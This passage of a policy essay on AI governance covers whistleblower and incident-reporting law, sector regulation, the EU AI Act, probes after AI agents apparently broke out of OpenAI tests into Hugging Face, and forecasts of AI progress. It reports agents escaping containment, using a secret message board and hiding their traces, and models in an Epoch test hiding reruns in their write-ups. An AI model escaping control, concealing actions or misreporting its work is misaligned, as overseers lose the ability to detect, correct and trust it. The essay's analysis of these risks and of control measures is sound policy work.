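Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who saw agents using a secret message board would probably not qualify, and neither would a contractor. Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or violation, but letting a risky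 test continue may not be illegal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors and former employees across the United States and stop companies from using contracts to make people give up its protections. The EU has had an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act since November 2025, and its general whistleblower law has covered such reports since August 2026.

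Widening SB 53's whistleblower protection would improve the law and cost a company nothing unless it retaliated. It might not have helped in June, though, because the OpenAI staff who let the test continue seem to have misjudged the danger, and people don't report something they consider harmless.

### Events that nobody detects or survives

Disclosure has had some effect. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all changed how they run tests within about three months of their incidents. But they did so after voluntary disclosures and public criticism, not because of a reporting law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

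The legal deadlines start only once a company knows about an incident, so a company that never looks for incidents has none to report. A company that notices each incident with probability q will miss an average of (1 − q)/q incidents before it notices one, or nine if it notices one in ten. Better monitoring and regular searches of old transcripts would raise q, and a law could require both. But agents that learn to disguise their actions would lower q.

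Reporting also depends on people surviving the event. Aviation became safer over decades partly because investigators and other airlines could learn from each crash. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help could kill millions of people before anyone learned from it, and an AI system that escaped human control might not allow a second attempt. For these dangers, the most useful reports concern near misses like the alert of 27 June. SB 53, as Newsom signed it, does not require such reports.

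## Regulation by sector

An incident report is useful only if it reaches someone with the knowledge and authority to act on it. Many fields that use AI already have regulators who can do this. Advocates of sector regulation want medical regulators to oversee AI in hospitals, transport regulators to oversee it in vehicles, and financial and employment regulators to oversee it in banks and workplaces. These regulators know what tends to go wrong in their fields, and many can already stop a dangerous product or practice.

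In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, probably in part because of automated high-speed trading. Financial regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too sharply, without having to wait for a general law on algorithms.

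Narayanan and Kapoor also favour polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities share oversight of a technology and none is in charge of everything. Ideally the regulators would compete. If one makes a mistake or gets too close to the industry, the others still work, and a rule that succeeds in one field can spread to the next. The drawbacks are that companies may look for the most lenient regulator, and some products will fall under no authority's remit or have to satisfy two.

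### How an AI medical device reaches patients

Medicine is a good test of the sector approach because American regulators authorised their first AI-enabled device in 1995. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. By September 2026 its list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

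The FDA has three routes to market. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, normally requires clinical trials. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with lower risks. For 510(k) clearance, the maker only has to show that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 percent of the AI devices on the 2025 list had come through 510(k).

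A company that has built a program to mark possible bleeding on brain scans submits to the FDA a description of the program's purpose, a comparison with an existing product, and test results, often from old scans with known diagnoses. It does not have to try the program on new patients. Once the program is on sale, the company must report serious malfunctions and injuries to a public FDA database, and doctors may report them too. If the company finds a fault, it issues a recall, which for software often means correcting the program rather than withdrawing it. A company that expects to keep retraining its program can ask the FDA to approve a plan for the changes in advance.

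*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly later list and found 182 recalls across 60 of 950 devices. Of these recalls, 109 concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

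The easy route to market may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found that companies recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one, but the gap shrank after they adjusted for other differences between the devices. They estimated that a typical radiology product had a 4.9 percent risk of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7 percent risk with one, though both estimates were highly uncertain. Requiring studies would probably prevent some recalls, but fewer than the raw figures suggest.

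Monitoring after approval looks weaker still. Ren and colleagues found no report for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in either the FDA's database or the safety notices of 18 European countries. Among the problems reported for recalled devices, the most common was that staff had not used the product as its maker expected. This supports the case for regulators who understand hospitals, but it also means that they cannot learn enough from tests done before a device goes on sale. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* recommends repeatedly checking how each product performs where it is used.

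Both studies measured recalls, not injuries, so they can't show how many patients AI devices have harmed. They also cover an older kind of AI. As of September, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. Patients and doctors can still ask a general chatbot medical questions. The FDA's rules for devices usually don't cover such a chatbot, because its developer does not sell it for diagnosis or treatment.

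### "High-risk" categories and the EU AI Act

The European Union took a more general approach with its AI Act, which covers almost every field and sorts AI by risk. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and requires chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have separate duties.

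Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to labelling all AI in insurance as high-risk also applies to other fields, such as hiring. They add that AI will create new tasks, which regulators may misclassify if they set the categories in advance. The AI Act draws finer distinctions than a sector-wide label, since a system that performs only a narrow procedural task can fall outside the high-risk rules even in a sensitive field. Its provider must still assess whether it qualifies and register the system. In July 2026 the EU also narrowed the rules for products. According to the law firm Cooley, an AI function that only assists the user is no longer automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone.

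A second criticism is that some laws treat every decision as either fully automated or not. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans, and its staff review every refusal and a tenth of the approvals. If the law treats this as fully automated because staff don't review every case, the bank has the same duties as a competitor that reviews nothing, so it has less reason to pay reviewers. EU data protection law makes this kind of distinction by restricting serious decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The AI Act mostly avoids it, because its high-risk duties apply whether or not a person makes the final decision, and the human oversight it requires depends on the risk.

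The high-risk rules do not apply until the end of 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether they hold back useful products. The table is based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
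| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse images |
| December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit |
| August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

In July, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for products. It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance were not ready. The delay is some evidence for regulating by sector, since writing standards for many fields at once proved slow.

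The same reform moved AI in machinery largely under existing machinery law, so that makers would not have to follow two sets of rules. The industry group DigitalEurope (2026) wanted the same for medical devices, radio equipment and other products, and insisted that this was not deregulation. The European Parliament also wanted this change, but national governments kept both sets of rules for medical devices, according to the trade association MedTech Europe. The Commission has separately proposed moving AI in medical devices under medical device law.

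### What general rules can add

One advantage of a general law is that it can ban harmful products that no sector regulator has an obvious duty to stop. An app that undresses people in photographs, for example, is not a medical device, a vehicle or a financial product, but the AI Act now bans selling it in the EU. The Act also bans selling a general image generator that foreseeably produces sexual deepfakes and lacks reasonable safeguards.

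General rules also suit models that underlie many products. If a hospital, a bank and an airline all build on the same model, three regulators could each test it and find the same flaw, but only its developer could correct it for everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn against making a developer answer for every use of its model, because it can't foresee them all. The developer can still be responsible for the model's security and for testing its capabilities.

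The AI Act already divides the work in roughly this way. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and products that a developer builds on its own model. National authorities still lead supervision in areas such as policing, border control and finance. The Act is less centralized than its reputation suggests. A country could combine sector rules for uses of AI with general rules for the companies that develop it.

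### Tests that belong to no sector

The incidents of 2026 were a problem for the sector approach because they happened before there was a product to regulate. OpenAI was testing its agents, not selling them to a hospital or a bank, when they broke into Hugging Face. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test. Regulators in Washington and Brussels are now trying to regulate such tests with powers that lawmakers designed mainly for products on the market.

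In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

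The request for marketing materials suggests how the FTC might build a case. If a company told customers that it tested its models securely when it did not, the agency could call that deceptive. A deception claim would be harder to bring against a company that promised nothing. The main victim of the best-known incident was also another business, not a consumer. For a first violation, the FTC usually obtains an order governing future conduct rather than a fine. Such an order could still require better containment of AI agents, with penalties if the company broke it.

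The European Commission has more suitable powers. Since August, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of their global turnover. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. However, the unit in charge had only 36 people when these powers began, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents about their incidents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

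Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The legal dispute is about an exemption for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The Commission holds that developers of advanced models must manage serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on this. The Act is product law, built around ideas such as "placing on the market", and it is unclear how these apply to an unsold model that has attacked a real company.

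The exemption might protect the wrong people. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish their models online alongside a paper could be liable under the Act. A large company might avoid liability for a far more dangerous model if it keeps the model on its own servers.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, withdrawing a model from sale does not help if the company never sold it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company can also announce that it has shut down one model and continue with another. He suggests that regulators consider limiting models' internet access until the company fixes its safety problems. That would address the cause of these incidents more directly than a fine, but the EU should first state clearly that the Act covers internal tests.

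### Liability for what AI agents do

Liability, which Kapoor and Narayanan favour, could fill part of the gap, because a victim need not belong to a particular sector to sue. But until lawmakers settle who is liable, a company might argue that it never told its agents to attack anyone and could not have foreseen the attack. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the hack may show how far existing law applies.

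European law has a similar gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses calls for new legislation since the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individual people, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it. Gori notes that a manufacturer can also defend itself by arguing that it lost control of the product against its will. A court would then have to decide whether a company that failed to contain its agents should benefit from that defence.

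Liability also depends on the victim knowing whom to sue, which Hugging Face learned only from OpenAI. If victims can trace only one incident in five, a company expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm it causes and has too little reason to prevent the rest. No company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. For harms that large or hard to trace, liability has to work alongside rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

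### Federal and state law in the United States

American states have passed the main laws on frontier developers, and the federal government has tried to stop them. The Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override a state law; only Congress or the courts can. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, so California's SB 53 remains in force.

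State laws fit polycentric governance because states can try different rules and act when Congress does not. In his Jotwell review, Ohm counts state legislators who oppose preemption among those who could find support in the normal-technology view. Companies object that a patchwork of rules is expensive. This objection is weak against the frontier-model laws, which resemble one another and apply to a handful of rich developers. It has more force for a small firm that sells hiring software in all 50 states and may have to meet several definitions of a high-risk decision.

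Congress could reasonably set one standard for frontier developers, whose models people use in every state, and leave states free to regulate AI in fields they already oversee, such as insurance. But if Congress overrode state laws before a federal body had the staff and legal powers to replace them, internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in would have even less oversight than they have now.

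## What happens to the agenda if capabilities arrive sooner

New laws, trained inspectors and replacement hospital equipment take a year or more to put in place, so they are most useful if dangerous AI abilities arrive slowly enough for governments to prepare. In late 2026, several groups published evidence that progress had sped up, while others found that AI still could not do research on its own.

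### Evidence that progress has sped up

The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them.

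The public part of the case for a speed-up rests on an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or other companies had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

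Outsiders can check only some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up, but that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

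Five days after METR published its estimate, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4 percent.

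All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

METR's report was the largest single source of evidence for this forecast, so the forecast is not independent confirmation. The group's expectations have also swung widely. When it published AI 2027 in April 2025, three of its members had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that can do virtually everything people do. By that November, they had moved these dates back to 2030, 2033 and 2035. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July the group raised the figure to about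 75 percent. Four months later, it judged AI's contribution to research to be five months ahead of the scenario.

Mathematics provides evidence that anyone can check. The Decoder reported that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder looked at the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of them in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

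### Evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone

A mathematician can check a finished proof without running an experiment, but most research has no such clear test of success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test AI on this harder kind of research. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new way to train language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. It compared the results with a recent method from human researchers that neither model had seen. That method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

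GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older ideas, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. Anyone using them for research would therefore have to check everything the models reported. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still could not match it.

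In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar failure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that researchers had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues use this result in their work on self-improvement and see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and on open-ended ones.

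Epoch also tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. It concluded that the models could not yet automate its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

These tests may understate what a leading company can do. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that companies have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power than outside testers. Owen and Bye themselves describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

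Some experts expect a much slower transition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the mathematical results and METR's report. The milestone is also much harder to reach than automating AI research, because it covers every such occupation, including ones where good data are scarce.

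The two bodies of evidence are compatible. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people choose what to investigate. For the resilience agenda, it matters which dangerous abilities have a clear test of success. Hacking has one, because an attack either gets into a system or fails, so defenders should expect AI to improve at it quickly. Making a virus is harder to practise, because each attempt takes materials and days or weeks in a laboratory.

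### A joint forecast that has partly failed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists points on which members of both camps agreed. They expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AIs would "not be able to independently discover new science".

If mathematics counts as science, the last part of the forecast proved wrong about six months later, when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture. Nine mathematicians verified the proof, but human mathematicians also rely on others to check their work, so this does not by itself mean the model lacked independence. The forecast still holds for sciences that need experiments, including machine learning, where the agents in Epoch's test failed.

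The prediction about jobs looks sound so far. But half of the people who made the joint forecast have changed their minds about its main claim, that AI able to do virtually everything people do would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project now thinks very similar AI could well arrive before 2028.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy such AI within a decade. They had written earlier that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself recursively. METR's estimate makes that possibility harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that recursive self-improvement has begun, because people still direct the research at Anthropic.

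### The argument about bottlenecks

The AI Futures Project began its critique of the normal-technology view with how quickly people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their evidence for slow adoption from cautious institutions, such as hospitals and courts. The critics reply that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. They cite a survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, usually without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

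Surveys like these show how quickly people try AI, but doctors can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without their hospital changing how it works. The critics have a stronger point about AI companies, which are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can adopt a new model as soon as they have trained it. If AI speeds up its own development, slow adoption in hospitals will not delay that.

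Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that progress has speed limits, because in areas such as driving a system can learn only from slow and costly experience. The critics answered that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. They argued that self-driving cars took decades because the software needed far more examples than a person does, and that future AI may need fewer. One reader replied that people may be born with much of the skill, which AI would have to acquire some other way.

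Both sides expect AI to take over AI research step by step. The critics argue that gradual change can still be too fast to handle, and compare it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but far too steep to ski down.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. They think that AI that matches people at everything would have to learn from real use, which would slow its development. They also doubt that high benchmark scores mean AI can do the corresponding job, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They suggest that even AI research may have a bottleneck, citing a study of 241 academic subjects which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

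Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reduces the normal-technology view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general enough to behave differently from earlier technologies. The view also expects that people will choose to keep humans in charge and not skimp on safety as AI becomes more tempting to use. The distinction is useful because a society could get the prediction right and still make the wrong choice.

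Present evidence supports the reply about bottlenecks more strongly for the wider economy than for AI companies. Hospitals and factories still change slowly, but Anthropic appears to have sped up its research within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI raised donations by three times as much as professional fundraisers did. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a mild example of acting against one's own interests, but the result still counts against the prediction.

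### What Kapoor and Narayanan have revised

The critics had also warned against trusting companies to be careful. In July 2025 an untested update led Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to call itself "MechaHitler", and the company put it back into service after a brief pause. Over a year later, after AI agents had broken out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had trusted companies' basic precautions too much and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

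They now want more investment in control, meaning measures such as isolation and monitoring that limit what an AI system can do even if it does not share its makers' aims. They argue that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They also want researchers to turn existing methods into usable tools, and companies to reorganise so that staff use them. With this investment, they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI.

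The two maintain that many of their distinctive claims have held up, including their expectation that dangerous behaviour would emerge gradually enough for people to notice and respond. They see support for this in the summer's incidents, which made rogue agents widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small.

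This is a fair reading of the known incidents, but incidents in which agents hid their traces well would have gone unnoticed. Gradual change also helps only if someone recognises a warning and responds to it, and OpenAI's agents had weeks to act after staff first noticed something odd.

### Lead times if warning shrinks

When a defence's lead time exceeds the adaptation buffer, society is exposed for the difference. A six-month buffer is a reasonable starting point for hacking, since Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. The table compares it with a three-month buffer. The last column keeps the six-month buffer but assumes that every lead time doubles because the same staff and money must also cover a second threat. All figures are in months.

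| Part of the agenda, with an example | Lead time | Does AI shorten it? | Exposed, 6-month buffer | Exposed, 3-month buffer | Exposed, lead time doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for defenders: fix a reported flaw | 0.5 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open models: set one up to analyse attacks | 1 | Partly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrastructure: train staff to run pumps by hand | 3 | Hardly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology: bring DNA screening rules into effect | 11 | Only the checks | 5 | 8 | 16 |
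| State capacity: build a testing institute | 12 | Partly | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Incident reporting: bring a signed law into force | 12 | Hardly | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Biology: build an outbreak detection network | 24 | Partly | 18 | 21 | 42 |
| Regulation by sector: write general rules for a new technology | 24 | Partly | 18 | 21 | 42 |
| Adoption: set up retraining for displaced workers | 24 | Partly | 18 | 21 | 42 |
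| Infrastructure: replace hospitals' old equipment | 36 | Hardly | 30 | 33 | 66 |

Some of these lead times come from real cases. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The White House allowed 11 months for its DNA screening policy to take full effect, and Britain built its testing institute in about a year. New York's reporting law takes effect about a year after signature, not counting the time legislators took to pass it. The two-year figure for a detection network is the Institute for Progress's lower estimate, and American aviation regulators took about as long to replace individual drone exemptions with general rules. The figures for open models, manual operation, retraining and hospital equipment are assumptions.

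Halving the warning adds at most three months to any exposed period, while doubling the lead time adds 11 to 36 months for the slow defences. A government facing several threats should therefore worry more about overloaded officials and budgets than about losing a few months' notice. The estimates in the last column are too pessimistic where one defence covers several dangers. For example, a network that reads all the genetic material in a sample can detect two new viruses as easily as one.

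Faster progress also makes each month of exposure more dangerous. If models improve twice as fast, a rival still six months behind will gain abilities in those six months that would once have taken a year to develop.

AI speeds up the parts of the agenda that are mostly computer work. It can find a software flaw, then write and test a fix within hours, and it can check a DNA order for about a dollar. It helps much less with laws, factories, buildings and trained officials. Legislators still have to agree on a bill that a model drafted in minutes, and workers still have to make the air filter it designed and install it in thousands of schools. A new inspector can learn from AI but still needs experience and the authority to stop a test.

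AI also makes any remaining slow step more useful to attackers. Epoch had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws they fixed and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Writing fixes faster therefore does little to protect a hospital that takes months to install them, and a published fix may even help attackers find the flaw.

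The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to overcome some of the slow steps, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might shorten lead times, but officials would have to trust advice from the same kind of system they were trying to guard against.

Toner admits that the adaptation buffer might not be enough. She imagines several new kinds of misuse arriving within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and possibly a loss of control over superintelligent AI. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could defeat the strategy. If someone discovered a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking, the danger would be widely available as soon as it was foreseeable, leaving no buffer. She would still rather prepare than rely on permanent restrictions, which she expects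 to become more invasive and less effective over time.

### Risks that resilience leaves uncovered

Even if governments built every defence in time, some dangers would remain, including rapid progress that a company keeps secret. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that point. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

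The gap between the two versions was small, but outsiders could not have discovered it. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic had not released. Abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

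If a company keeps a new ability secret, the buffer is shorter because nobody outside can prepare for it. Secrecy matters even more if the company's own systems cause the harm, since the ability can then do damage without spreading. Both camps agreed in their joint essay that rapid secret progress would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Disclosure rules could reveal such progress, but a government would still need the power to make the company stop.

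Resilience also gives limited protection against very capable AI systems that escape human control. Toner excludes this danger from her argument because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. The AI Futures Project accepts that control can work while AI is close to human ability, and values it as a way to gain time. It compares relying on ordinary safeguards beyond that level to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. An opponent with enough skill and resources will find another way in, so the project would rather make sure that AI's goals don't lead it to attack. It adds that defenders cannot rely on AI systems that are themselves misaligned.

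Kapoor and Narayanan disagree, and would invest first in control and in defences against specific dangers such as hacking and engineered viruses. These defences are still worth having if the attacker is an AI system. A hospital's generator, for example, works no matter who cut off the power. But the defences limit particular kinds of damage and do not return an AI system to human control. They would be weakest against an opponent that could keep finding new methods when earlier ones failed.

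The remaining danger is that one state gains a lasting lead. Resilience can help a country withstand a cyberattack or an epidemic, but it does not stop a rival from gaining military or economic dominance through better AI. Leads currently appear to be short, since open models follow closed ones within months. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

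AI self-improvement could still make a short lead much more valuable. If progress doubled in pace, a five-month lead would equal ten months of progress at the old rate, and more if the pace kept rising. Wide adoption would strengthen a country's economy in the meantime, but might not close such a gap. Governments that fear this outcome would have to rely on deterrence, agreements with rivals or their own frontier research.

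## Policies that hold under either forecast, and when to change course

Experts disagree by decades about when AI will outperform people at most work, but governments have to set budgets and write laws now. If, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold, nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, governments cannot choose policies for preventing one in the usual way, by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and picking the option with the lowest total. They can still compare policies by how bad the results would be if the forecast behind each one turned out to be wrong.

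### Choosing a policy by regret

The regret of a policy in a given future is how much worse it does than the policy that would have been best in that future. A cautious government can choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule decision theorists call minimax regret. The rule requires estimates of how well each policy would do in each future, but not of how likely each future is.

The example below compares three policies using invented costs, which include the harm AI does, the money the government spends and the benefits people lose. A trigger is a sign of danger that a government chooses in advance and ties to a planned response, such as a temporary limit on the riskiest research.

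| Policy | Cost if progress is slow | Cost if progress is fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience only | 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Restriction only | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Resilience plus prepared triggers | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If AI progress is slow, restriction deprives people of useful products. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI proves to be a normal technology. Resilience alone leaves people exposed if progress is fast, because the slowest defences will not be ready in time. Triggers waste a little work if progress is slow, since somebody prepares a response that nobody uses.

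The third policy is by far the best, but only if the trigger works. Suppose officials miss the sign or don't act on it, and the policy's loss under fast progress is 9 as a result.

| Policy, if the trigger fails | Cost if progress is slow | Cost if progress is fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience only | 2 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Restriction only | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
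| Resilience plus prepared triggers | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The third policy still ranks first, but narrowly. Resilience alone has the same costs as before but looks better, because the best alternative under fast progress now costs 6 instead of 5. A weakness of minimax regret is that changing one option can alter how the others compare.

If its trigger works, the third policy has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of fast progress is above one in six. If the trigger fails, this is true only when that chance is between 50 and 57 percent. On these numbers, triggers are worth preparing even if fast progress seems unlikely, but most of their value depends on people acting on them.

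### What both camps endorsed in November 2025

Another way to find policies that hold under either forecast is to ask people from both camps. At a workshop in July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed to find any. In their joint essay for Asterisk, they endorsed these policies:

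- Fund research on alignment, but treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and develop controls that work even if alignment fails.
- Don't let current AI systems run critical systems on their own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making.
- Require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
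- Build enough technical expertise in government to follow the industry and coordinate defences.
- Help AI spread through the economy, without forcing it into everything as fast as possible.
- Watch for rapid AI progress in secret, and get information about capabilities and safety incidents to the public quickly.

This covers much of the resilience agenda. The essay takes no position on open models, chip controls or liability, or on what a government should do if it discovers a company's AI improving itself in secret.

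The camps disagree widely on that last point. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future its forecasters would like to see, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Narayanan and Kapoor think such drastic measures are unnecessary.

The joint list therefore gives governments policies to start with but no rule for when to go further. Such a rule would need early indicators of which forecast was coming true, and both camps were working on these.

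### The Institute for Progress's criteria and "pacing"

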